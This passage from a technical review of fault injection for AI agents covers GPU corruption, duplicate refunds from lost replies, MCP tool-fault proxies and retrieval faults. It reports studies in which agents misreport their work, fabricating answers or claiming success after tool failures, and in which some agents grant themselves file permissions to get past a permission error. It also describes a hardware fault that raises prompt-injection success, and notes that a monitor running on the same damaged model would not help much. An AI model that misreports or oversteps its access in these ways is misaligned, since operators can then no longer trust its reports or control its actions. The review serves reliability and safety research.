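Rubey and colleagues then picked one fault that had led Qwen3.6-27B to follow a prompt injection, and ran the model with that fault on all the AgentDojo samples. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31% without the fault. In the part of the benchmark that imitates the chat program Slack, they succeeded 92% of the time, up from 57%. The agent completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 56% before, so a check of ordinary performance would not have revealed the fault.

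The researchers chose this fault because it had already done harm, so it can't represent faults in general. Running it on the other samples still fairly tested whether the harm extended beyond the original case, and apparently it did. How often a random fault behaves like this is unknown. An average near zero could still include a few dangerous faults among thousands of harmless ones. If a company serves every customer from one loaded copy of a model, a single harmful fault could affect all of them until the company reloads the model. A second model that reviews the agent's actions would not help much if it ran on the same damaged copy.

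The results on harmful actions are weaker. With faults injected, the rate rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.6% to 4.5% for Granite4.1-30B. All the fault-free rates are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that each model had only about 18 fault-free runs on this benchmark. If so, Qwen3.6-27B had six harmful runs without faults, and chance alone could easily produce the increase. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation.

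### What goes wrong in real GPUs

Injected faults are useful to the extent that they resemble real ones. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for silent corruption during 35 million GPU-hours of model training at ByteDance. Their software repeated or cross-checked selected calculations and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure.

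Each of these incidents recurred on the same GPU, so the cause was defective hardware, not a passing particle. But the defects were erratic. One GPU ran the same small training job 50 times and went wrong once, and the manufacturer's diagnostic tests identified only two of eight faulty machines. These results undercut the assumption that permanent faults are relatively easy to detect, which is part of the reason *ReaLM* (2025), a study of calculation errors in language models, leaves them out.

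*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Many had worked properly for months, and about 40% of the defects appeared around a year after installation. Whether a GPU made a mistake often depended on the operation and the numbers involved. ECC error counts did not predict the defects, because the faults were in the computing circuits, not memory. Lei and colleagues did find a memory fault in one of the eight machines they studied in detail, where ECC missed a single flipped bit that it should have corrected.

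Real silent corruption tends to come from a particular worn GPU that occasionally miscalculates on particular inputs, unlike two random flips in a stored weight. Rubey and colleagues chose a fault that is simple to define and repeat, which is reasonable for a first study, but their percentages may not apply to real corruption. A more realistic experiment would run agents on GPUs that operators have withdrawn as defective and compare them with agents doing the same tasks on healthy GPUs.

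### From injected faults to a rate per hour

To get a failure rate from these results, engineers also need to know how often faults occur and how long each one stays in place. For a damaged weight, a rough formula is

extra failed tasks per GPU-hour = λ × u × w × T × n × d

The table shows one set of values, three of which are invented:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | detected double-bit errors per GPU-hour | 17 in 2.1 million |
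| u | similar errors that go undetected, for each one detected | 0.01 (invented) |
| w | share of the memory that holds weights | 0.56 |
| T | hours until someone reloads the model | 24 (invented) |
| n | tasks per hour | 100 (invented) |
| d | extra failures per task with a damaged weight | 0.042 |

The first value comes from *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs in a university computing centre. The third is based on the assumption that 27 billion weights of two bytes each share 96 GB of memory with other data. The last is the drop in accuracy on HomeBench.

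Hardware faults therefore add little to the model's everyday mistakes, about five extra failed tasks per million GPU-hours. In the same period, the undamaged model would get about 24 million tasks wrong, because it fails about a quarter of HomeBench. Even if u were 1 instead of 0.01, hardware faults would add only about 460 failures.

A safety case is about rare and serious failures, and no value of d is available for those. To estimate it, engineers would first have to define a dangerous action for their own pipeline, such as paying a refund to a stranger, and then count such actions in matched runs with and without faults. If one fault in 1,000 led to a dangerous action, the count would again require about 3,000 runs with faults.

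They would also need the rate of silent faults in machines that serve models to users. The 18 incidents at ByteDance amount to about one per 2 million GPU-hours. That is about 50 times the hourly limit for ASIL D, although the limit counts violations of a safety goal and most incidents might never cause one. The figure also comes from training, which uses a GPU differently. The rate changed as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second. Zheng and colleagues found that a defective GPU usually gets worse with age. Anyone quoting a single hourly rate would have to specify how old the machines are and how quickly the operator replaces bad ones.

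The operator has most control over T. Every hour, a program could compare a checksum of the weights in memory with one from the original file, which would cut the average life of a damaged weight from 24 hours to about half an hour. This check would miss errors from a GPU that miscalculates with intact weights. To detect temporary calculation errors, Huang and colleagues had the model generate the first token of its answer twice and compared the two. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.4%. But a damaged weight would usually produce the same wrong token both times, so an operator would need both checks to cover both kinds of fault.

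## Crashes and lost replies during a tool action

Lost network messages are much more common than hardware faults in a model. Suppose a customer paid €100 in one charge for a kettle and a toaster. The refund agent asks the payment firm to return €40 for the kettle but receives no reply. The customer may receive €80 if the pipeline sends the request again, or nothing if it stops.

The €40 refund could be paid twice because the order also includes a toaster. According to the payment company Stripe's *Create a refund* page, a shop can make several partial refunds on a charge, as long as their total doesn't exceed the charge. A second €40 refund would therefore go through on this order, but it would fail if the order were only for the €40 kettle.

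Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* lists three points at which a request can fail. The connection may never open, the work may stop halfway, or the work may finish but the reply may get lost. For example, if a shop sends a request to a payment firm and the connection never opens, the shop can safely try again. In the other two cases, it often can't tell whether the payment went through.

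### Keys, records and reconciliation

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying €40 is not. An idempotency key can make the payment safe to repeat. The shop's software creates a unique key for the refund and sends it with the request, and the payment firm saves the key with the result. If another request arrives with that key, the firm returns the saved result without paying again.

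The shop also needs a durable action record, a list on disk of the actions it has started and finished. The pipeline must write an action's entry before it sends the request, or a crash could leave the shop with no record of the refund. Databases use the same precaution, called write-ahead logging, which *LogAct* (2026) describes. Reconciliation means asking the target, here the payment firm, what happened and correcting the record to match.

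| Time | Event | Shop's action record | Payment firm's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | pipeline creates key K-71 and saves the planned refund | started | nothing |
| 10:00:01 | pipeline sends the request with the key | started | nothing |
| 10:00:02 | payment firm pays | started | €40 paid, K-71 |
| 10:00:03 | shop's server crashes before the reply arrives | started | €40 paid, K-71 |
| 10:04:00 | server restarts and finds an unfinished refund | started | €40 paid, K-71 |
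| 10:04:01 | pipeline asks the firm about the refund and finds it | finished | €40 paid, K-71 |

If the pipeline found no refund at 10:04:01, it would send the request again with the same key, K-71. That is safe even if the first request is still on its way. A new key would be dangerous because the firm would treat the request as a second refund.

Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells shops to retry with the same idempotency key only during the first 24 hours, because Stripe may delete the key after that. If the outcome is still unknown by then, the shop should look up the refund instead of sending another request. A retry may also fail to reveal the outcome. After an internal server error, Stripe saves the error with the key, so a retry returns the same error even if the money has gone out.

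### Interrupting an action at ten points

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these safeguards in November 2026 on a runtime, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. The runtime acted on a small database with three operations: adding an alert, updating a ticket, and changing a case's state if it was still in the expected one. The database kept its own log of every operation, so Xu could compare what had happened with what the runtime had recorded.

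| When the fault occurs | Injected faults |
|---|---|
| before the action | invalid permission; crash after the runtime has reserved the action; crash after it has marked the action as under way |
| after the action | lost or delayed reply; crash before the runtime records completion; failure to save evidence; failure to record completion |
| at other moments | pause or forced stop; repeated delivery of a request; tampering with saved evidence |

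Xu compared four versions of the runtime. The simplest acted even without valid permission and kept no lasting record. Another refused unauthorised actions, and a third added permissions and an ordinary log on disk. The full version had a durable action record, keys that the target honoured, reconciliation, and sealed evidence (a log protected against undetected changes). Three ablations each removed one group of safeguards from the full version. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, including 4,000 without faults on each platform.

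The counts in the table were the same on both platforms:

| Version | Trials with a repeated effect | Effects with no completed entry in the action record | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| each of the three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | no recovery procedure |
| full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 300 of 300 |
| without the action record | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 200 of 300 |
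| without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | not reported for these faults |

The version without reconciliation never repeated an effect, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed an effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The shop would pay the customer once but keep the refund on its unfinished list until someone looked it up.

Some of these results nearly follow from the design. A runtime that keeps no action record cannot have a completed entry, so 170 out of 170 is unsurprising. The trials are more useful as a check that the full runtime's code still worked when Xu killed the process at awkward moments.

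The 200 trials used to compare repeated effects cover crashes and repeated deliveries. Xu could not confirm that the lost-reply faults in the first round had occurred, so reran them with better logging. In the rerun, each simpler version repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials, while the full runtime did not repeat any.

The total of 66 repeated actions depends on the mix of operations. The simpler versions repeated all 32 alerts and all 34 ticket updates, but none of the 34 case changes, because the target rejected a second change to the same case. A repeated ticket update may be harmless if it writes the same value again.

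A partial refund without a key is like an alert, since every request adds another payment. Adding a condition to the request can make it more like a case change. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes one for shops that use its software. Each refund request includes the amount already refunded, and the server rejects the request if that amount is wrong. After the first €40 has been refunded, a second request that still gives the earlier total as €0 fails. If the first refund went through and the pipeline always retried after a lost reply, the rate of double refunds would be 100% without the condition and 0% with it.

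### The cost of the full runtime

The full runtime completed about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. On Linux, throughput fell from 319 to 42. If the operations ran one at a time, each took about 21 milliseconds longer, which a customer would hardly notice in an agent whose model takes seconds to reply. Delays varied more on Windows, where Xu stored the output on an external USB drive, and the 95th percentile of latency was 1.32 seconds higher than with the simplest version. Refusing unauthorised actions did not measurably reduce throughput.

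Faults in saving evidence caused a bigger problem, leaving 75 of 100 trials unresolved. The full runtime saves its evidence after the target has acted, and it doesn't mark an action as complete without that evidence. A refund would still be paid, but it would stay on the unfinished list. This is sensible if an auditor must be able to prove every payment, but it means more work for staff if the evidence disk fails on a busy day.

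### Replaying captured replies

Xu collected the model replies before the fault trials and ran no model during them. Two language models answered 24 invented cases twice each, which gave 96 replies containing 42 distinct proposed actions. Every version of the runtime received the same replies.

This choice makes classical fault injection apply almost unchanged, because the part under test is ordinary deterministic software. A tool action goes through a fixed series of steps, so an engineer can list the gaps between them and force a crash in each. The saved replies provide the test input, and the test oracle only has to count entries in the target's log. The engineer doesn't have to make the difficult assumptions about a model's specification and its behaviour under test.

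However, repeating a deterministic test adds little evidence. The lost-reply trials reused only 12 of the cases. The full runtime did better than the simplest one in eight of these and tied with it in four. A statistical test that treats every trial as independent gives a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ that such a difference would arise by chance. Xu's rough calculation from the eight cases gives 1 in 128, and it still assumes that the cases are independent. The two platforms aren't separate replications either, because they ran the same code on the same inputs.

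Xu is also the study's only author and has not released the code or data. Each trial ran on a single computer against a target built for the experiment. A real payment firm may be slow to list a new refund, or be offline when the shop checks for it.

Captured replies can also turn a past accident into a regular test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a program that records each model reply and tool result in a run, then replays some of them while new code handles the rest. In one of the paper's six incidents, a tool took the refund amount from the order's ID number. The test replays the model's original request and runs the tool live, so it fails with the old tool and passes with a corrected one that caps refunds.

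If a test replays the tool's result as well as the model's replies, the tool's code never runs, and the same bad refund appears even after the developer has fixed the bug. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see which ones the tests would detect. Tests that ran the tool live detected 51, while tests that replayed everything detected none. Another 110 changes were impossible to detect from these recordings, mostly because a recording contains only one input. The replies in their six incidents came from simple stand-ins for a model, so the experiment tested the replay method but not its use with a real model.

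In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) recommends a similar test for crashes. A script supplies the model's side of the conversation, and the tester kills the program after the second of three tool results. After a restart, the first two results should still be there in the right order.

### What a live model does next

Xu's trials use captured replies, which cannot react to a fault. In many pipelines, the model receives the timeout as text and decides what to do about it, and the trials leave this decision out. The model's decision may also vary from run to run. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, describe a model that met the same unclear error in two runs. It checked before retrying in one and retried without checking in the other.

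Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied whether agents retry an action in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When the action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found no sign of the action and retried, and then the original request arrived. Across all faults, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

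Li proves that better reasoning would not solve this. Suppose an agent can't use a key and decides only from what it observes. In one case, its request never arrives, so to complete the refund it must send another by some time T. In a second case, the original request is delayed until after T. Every check before T gives the same result as in the first case, so the agent also sends another request, and the customer is refunded twice.

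The refund agent's approval check has the same weakness. The lost confirmation had a detection score of only 2 in the FMEA because this check looks for an earlier refund. But while the first payment is still in progress, the check finds no earlier refund and approves a second one.

Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When Li delayed requests by 90 seconds, 99% of runs were correct with a 120-second wait before checking. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% were correct with a one-hour wait, and the average task took about 50 simulated minutes. When every service supported keys and software attached them automatically, 94% of runs were correct and the average task took 1.5 minutes.

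Some safeguards made results worse. Client software that silently resent failed requests reduced the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%, because it repeated actions before the model received any sign of a problem. Another safeguard told the model that there would be a check before any retry. One strong model then requested human help less often, and its rate of duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

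Li recorded 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. But models don't always use the right key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two related models chose correctly every time. Ordinary code can avoid the risk by creating the key, saving it in the action record and attaching it to every retry, so that the model doesn't have to choose.

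A key prevents duplicate actions only if the target honours it. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on 12 tasks in which the reply was lost after the action had succeeded. Only three of the services recognised keys. Adding keys to every request eliminated duplicates on those three, but the share of trials with a duplicate across all 12 tasks fell only from 53% to 45%.

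## Tools that fail or return wrong values

A tool can also fail even when it replies on time. The refund agent's order tool might return an error because its password has expired, or a well-formed record with the wrong delivery date. Engineers can imitate either fault by changing the reply before it reaches the model. Many agents now call their tools through the same interface, MCP, so one program can change the replies for all of them.

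### A proxy between the agent and its tools

Under MCP, a server offers tools to language models. Each tool has a unique name and a description of its data format, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and the model decides when to call it. A client program inside the agent sends the call to the server and passes the reply back to the model.

A failed tool call can produce a tool error or a protocol error. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the model receives tool errors and can try to recover from them, but it never receives protocol errors. Engineers therefore have to inject a tool error to test how the model responds.

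Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, present MCP-Injector, a proxy between the client and the server. It answers the agent as a server would and calls the real server as an agent would, so neither needs any changes. For every tool call, the proxy goes through four steps:

1. Observe: it reads the tool's name and arguments.
2. Decide: it chooses whether to inject a fault, and which one, using random numbers from a fixed starting point called a seed.
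3. Act: it forwards the call, alters the reply, or answers in the server's place.
4. Record: it writes what it did to a log.

The proxy injects the same faults when the seed and the calls are the same, but an agent that makes different calls on its next run may encounter different faults even with the same seed.

MCP-Injector has six fault operators, each of which imitates one way for a tool to fail:

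| Operator | What the proxy does | What the refund agent might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | slightly alters about 8% of the words or numbers | a price of €41 instead of €40 |
| Incorrect output | replaces about 35% of them with random values of the same type | a scrambled order record |
| Invalid output | returns the wrong type of data | a bare number instead of a record |
| Explicit error | returns an error message | "access denied" |
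| Delayed response | waits 30 seconds before replying | the right record, half a minute late |
| Silent drop | never replies | nothing |

The proxy produces explicit errors and silent drops without contacting the server, so neither fault can simulate a payment that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost.

A schedule sets how long each fault lasts. A permanent fault affects every later call. A transient fault affects only one call. An intermittent fault can occur during a window of about four calls on average, and each call in that window has a small chance of triggering it.

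### Choosing the mix of faults

To decide how often to inject each fault, Iannillo and colleagues studied failures in real MCP servers. In September 2025, they collected 1,774 public code repositories and took up to 200 recent bug reports and proposed code changes from each. After they removed duplicates, build problems and non-English text, 57,240 discussion threads remained. GPT-4o then classified each thread by the type and persistence of the failure.

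Most of the threads, 42,411, did not describe a failure at all. The researchers also dropped about 1,000 whose type or persistence was unclear, which left 13,824. The weight of each fault is its share of these threads. Permanent explicit errors account for 9,075, so

weight = 9,075 / 13,824 ≈ 0.656

When the proxy picks a fault, it has a 65.6% chance of picking an error message that never goes away. Permanent faults of all types make up 91.3% of the total weight, intermittent faults 8.0% and transient faults 0.75%.

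Two researchers checked the classification of 117 threads, with a third to settle disagreements. Iannillo and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence, though it is unclear whether these figures compare the researchers with each other or with GPT-4o. The sample contained up to five threads from each combination of type and persistence, which is a sensible way to check rare categories. However, the researchers therefore checked only five of the 42,411 threads that GPT-4o had classified as non-failures. If 5% of those were failures, the collection would be missing about 2,100 faults, and a sample of five would usually contain none of them.

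A larger problem is that bug reports over-represent lasting faults. Someone whose tool fails for two seconds tries again and forgets about it, while someone whose tool fails every time has a reason to complain and can show the developer how to reproduce the problem. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their mix a stress profile. They also describe it as in line with a study of software faults from 18 space missions, but only 61.4% of those faults were reliably reproducible, a loose match for their 91.3%. *ChaosLLM*, an earlier paper by Iannillo, states that most production incidents are transient but gives no figure.

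Bug reports also can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the calls that worked. Twenty reports about a tool could come from 20 failures in 100 calls or 20 in a billion. Engineers can use the weights to choose which fault to inject, but they need logs from their own servers to estimate how often an agent will encounter one.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Engineers argued about the realism of injected software faults long before they had agents to test. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* is a 2016 survey of the field by Roberto Natella, who also worked on MCP-Injector, Domenico Cotroneo and Henrique Madeira. A program that flips a bit in memory leaves the same state as a particle strike that flips the same bit. A software fault is harder to imitate because it is a mistake that a programmer made and the testers missed. If ordinary tests would catch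 the injected mistake, the experiment tests the system against a fault that customers would never have met.

MCP-Injector imitates the results of bugs at the interface, which takes less work and is easier to control than writing artificial bugs. However, the altered replies may not look like those of a tool with a real bug. Iannillo and colleagues used bug reports to set how often each category of fault occurs, but they decided by hand what the faults look like, including that 35% of the words are replaced in an incorrect output. An order tool with a real bug seems more likely to return another customer's complete and consistent record than one in which a third of the words are random.

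ChaosLLM suggests that agents cope much better with a wrong tool result when it is obviously wrong. Iannillo gave five simple questions, such as converting €150 to dollars at a stated rate, to agents built on GPT-4, a smaller version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. Each agent answered each question three times under each of five faults, for a total of 225 runs. When a tool returned an obviously garbled answer, 37 of 45 runs still ended correctly and seven gave a wrong answer without warning. When the tool's answer was only slightly off, 20 of 45 ended correctly and 24 gave a wrong answer without warning, according to the results table (the text has 26).

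Even the 20 successes are weak evidence that the models can handle tool faults, because the models could answer most of these questions without a tool. In every run that succeeded even though a tool had stopped responding, the model had never called that tool. But the refund agent can't determine a delivery date without a tool.

In MCP-Injector, minor mistakes make up only 1.4% of the weights, and bug reports probably undercount them, as they do other silent faults.

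### What happened in 1,350 runs

Iannillo and colleagues tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. The 25 tasks, such as converting units or looking up national parks, each had their own MCP server. Every combination of task, model and framework ran with three seeds under each of three conditions: without the proxy, with the proxy but no faults, and with faults. This made 1,350 runs in total. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

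The proxy alone made no clear difference to the scores. With faults, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Unfinished runs counted as zero, but they account for little of the fall, because the average for tasks that the agent finished under both conditions dropped from 8.26 to 3.53.

This is a severe drop, but much of it was unavoidable. In most runs, the proxy drew a permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every tool on the server from then on. A bug report about one broken function could therefore contribute to a test in which no tool works. If every tool returns an error until the end of the run, even a perfect agent can only report that it can't complete a task that depends on them.

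The judge gave no credit for reporting a tool failure. In one run, the agent explained that it couldn't reach a map search and offered to try another approach, and scored 0 on every measure. In another, the agent converted units from memory without calling the tool, and scored 9.3 for task completion. A safety engineer would probably prefer the first agent. The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 mostly reflects how much these tasks depend on working tools, and much less how safely the agents coped without them.

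The injected mix also differed from the planned one. Permanent incorrect-output faults had a weight of 12.5% but made up 28.9% of the 1,905 faults in the log. Agents kept calling a tool that appeared to work, so those runs averaged 7.5 faults each, compared with 4.2 for permanent explicit errors. Intermittent faults rarely occurred. An intermittent explicit error had a chance of only 0.3 × 669 / 9,075, or about 2%, of firing on a given call, so most runs assigned one ended before it fired. Only nine faults in the experiment were intermittent or transient, which is too few to study.

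The paper's subtitle is *Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*. For each task, the researchers divided the score with faults by the score without them, and the larger model kept no larger share of its score than the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. An advantage or disadvantage of a third of the original score would fit the data, so the subtitle overstates the evidence. The two models also come from the same family, and neither could repair most of the faults.

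The frameworks differed somewhat more. LangChain, a popular open-source framework, lost the fewest points. The framework that came with the benchmark lost an extra 0.93 points, just enough to be statistically significant, but its runs contained 8.6 faults on average, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. After a failure, agents on the benchmark's framework usually tried a different tool, while agents on the other two more often stopped and answered. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model never identified a fault as permanent. It usually attributed the failure to a badly formatted request and tried again.

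### Error messages and bad data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests agents by recording a run with working tools, then repeating it with one tool reply changed. An agent that meets a timeout passes if it acknowledges the problem and doesn't make up a result, even if it doesn't finish the task.

Five agents, built on four models, each went through 120 scenarios. They passed 184 of 200 tests in which a tool visibly failed or changed its format, but only 95 of 200 in which it returned bad data:

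| Bad data | Passes out of 50 |
|---|---|
| out of date | 25 |
| two tools contradict each other | 26 |
| answer to a different question | 23 |
| empty reply without an error | 21 |

In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, clearly marked with its year. Three of the five agents presented the figure as current.

Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves but adapted most of the tool-failure scenarios from another benchmark, so some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) removed this difference in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* by changing only the content of the faulty reply. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained partial data, and in 16.0% when it was a message that the data were unavailable.

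In a test by Kaynar and colleagues, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half the rows, so the agent reported $32,000 instead of $48,750. The researchers added a monitor that checks the agent's figures against the tools' replies and asks for a correction when they don't match. Across all faults, this cut the share of invented answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. For incomplete data, the share fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the monitor starts after an error appears, and a reply with missing rows contains no error. The $32,000 was also the correct sum of the rows the agent received, so it matched the tool's reply.

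*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) also measured false alarms. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of runs in which the tool had worked. Given these false alarms, the 58.8% overstates how well the agents recognised wrong values. Interpreting such a test also requires knowing whether the agents had any evidence that a value was wrong.

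Requiring agents to give evidence for their claims can help when a tool fails openly. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2026) gave six models tasks that a failed tool had made impossible. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of answers. Telling them to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and requiring a fixed format with evidence for each claim reduced it to 0.8%. A wrong delivery date would probably pass this check, because the refund agent could cite the order record as evidence.

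### What counts as a recovery

The same behaviour can pass one test and fail another. AgentCheck requires an agent that meets a permission error to report it rather than work around it. Kaynar and colleagues ran one version of their test in which agents could change a file's permissions themselves, and they counted a right answer obtained this way as a correct recovery. The correct recovery rate for DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This is impressive problem-solving, but the same behaviour could be unwelcome in a shop's refund agent, because few owners would want it to grant itself access to the payment tool.

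The value of retrying depends just as much on the design of the test. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3, and its passes on timeouts rose from three out of ten to all ten. The set-up almost guarantees this result, because the fault affects a single call and the second attempt gets the real reply. Under MCP-Injector's permanent faults, the same retries would only have wasted time. To decide whether retries are worth adding, a company needs to know the actual proportion of short faults to lasting ones, and bug reports are a poor source for it.

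*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared two agent designs under mostly recoverable faults. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Reflexion does the same but also reviews its failures and revises its approach. The tasks were booking meetings and flights, handling support tickets and placing orders. A program checked the final state of the records to determine whether the agent had succeeded. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%).

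Gupta suggests that self-reflection may make faults worse, but the experiment is too small to establish that. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The evidence comparing types of fault is even weaker. Rate limits caused the most failures, five in 80 runs, while timeouts caused one. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

Checking the final state is objective, but it misses wrong answers that change no record. Kraishan found that runs with a wrong value ended in the expected state 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs of the same task matched each other 63.3% of the time. The wrong values barely affected the records because agents often only repeated them to the user. In the refund agent, a wrong delivery date can change the payment as well as the message, so the same kind of fault could do more harm.

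### Newer and larger models

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They stopped recorded runs of online-shopping software, each at a chosen tool reply. The model then took over after receiving the correct reply, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure. This gave 167 sets of three starting points that were identical except for that reply.

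| Share of tasks completed | Correct reply | Wrong reply | Obvious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 40.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Range for all ten models | 71.6–82.7% | 27.7–40.3% | 50.7–56.4% |

Wrong replies from tools cut the success rate roughly in half. Claude Opus 4.8 detected them more often than any other model, but only 33.6% of the time. The two closed models kept an average of 52% of their normal success rate and the eight open-weight models kept 39%, so stronger models did somewhat better. All ten models had to continue work that another program had started, and they might have checked replies to their own requests more carefully.

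Other recent models show the same weakness. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), GPT-5.4 reused the wrong value in 55.9% of its follow-ups to a silent failure. Kaynar and colleagues found that general ability does not guarantee that a model will report missing data honestly. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer in 62.9% of faulty runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 67.6%, but Haiku invented answers in 19.0% of those runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%.

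Larger models seem to recover slightly better. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared six open-weight models in *When Tools Fail*. For each tenfold increase in size, success with working tools rose by about 18 percentage points and recovery from faults by about 5. This trend is rough because the models came from several developers and differed in more than size, but it draws on a wider range of models than the comparison of two gpt-oss models.

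Zhu, Ma and colleagues also found that models can do much better when the prompt warns them that tools might fail and advises them how to recover. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.25% of tasks with working tools, but only 6.75% when one reply was wrong and a second attempt would have returned the right one. Adding the warning and advice raised this to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 5.75% to 27.75%. Kraishan tried a milder instruction, asking agents to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but it did not improve detection of wrong values. The longer warning may have worked partly because it revealed what the test was about.

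An agent that notices a wrong value also has to recover from it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, models that noticed a problem completed 65.5% of tasks if they called the tool again and 38.7% if they did not. Calling again could help because the second reply was always correct. If the refund agent's order tool has a permanent fault, it will return the same wrong delivery date every time, and the agent will need a separate source, such as the courier's delivery record.

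## Missing and misleading documents in retrieval

The refund agent's order tool looks up one record by its number, and anyone with the number can check the reply. The retriever has the vaguer task of finding the policy passages relevant to a customer's message, which it does by measuring how closely each passage resembles the message.

### How a retriever selects documents

Before any customer sends a message, a program cuts the shop's documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. When a message arrives, the model turns it into a vector too, and the retriever returns the chunks with the closest vectors.

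In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) describe two optional stages around this search. A rewriter rephrases the message beforehand, and a reranker reorders the results afterwards and passes on only the best. Where their five open-source pipelines allowed it, they used chunks of about 512 tokens, let the reranker choose from up to 64 chunks, and gave six to the language model.

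Older methods such as BM25 compare words instead of vectors. Both kinds of search rank the passages and return the top few, however poor the best match is. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) point out in *Search Engines Never Say No* that a failed search therefore looks the same as a successful one. If someone deletes the refund policy, the agent still gets its usual number of passages, all about something else.

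### Five faults in the policy store

| Fault | What the engineer changes | What the refund agent receives about the broken kettle |
|---|---|---|
| No result | replaces the search result with an empty list | nothing |
| Missing key passage | removes every passage that states the 30-day rule | passages on delivery times and warranties |
| Outdated version | replaces the 30-day rule with the old 60-day rule | a clear rule that no longer applies |
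| Similar but irrelevant passage | puts the rule for unwanted goods in place of the rule for faulty ones | "unopened goods within 14 days" |
| Conflict | stores the old and new rules together | 30 days and 60 days |

An empty result is easy to notice, and so is a conflict if the model compares the two passages. The other three faults are silent. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026), which tests retrieval systems by altering their documents, also lists an unresolved conflict between an old document and its update as a type of fault.

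The customer who bought the kettle qualifies for a refund under either time limit, so engineers need a customer whose order arrived between 30 and 60 days ago to test the outdated rule. The passage on unwanted goods is more dangerous in the kettle case because the customer has opened the box, which may lead the agent to refuse a refund that the shop owes.

### Enough information to answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Sufficient Context* whether wrong answers come from poor documents or from poor use of good ones. They define retrieved text C as sufficient context for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ to Q is plausible given the information in C. A′ doesn't have to be true, so one can apply the definition without knowing the right answer.

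This makes the label usable in a deployed system, but it also means the label can miss misleading documents. The shop's old 60-day rule would count as sufficient context because it answers the question clearly. Contradictory passages count as insufficient unless something in the text resolves the contradiction.

The researchers labelled 115 difficult examples by hand according to whether the context was sufficient, then tested automatic labellers on them. The best, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 93% of the time. They then used it to label questions from three collections: 452 from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, and 500 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where an answer often depends on several passages. It labelled 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions as having insufficient context.

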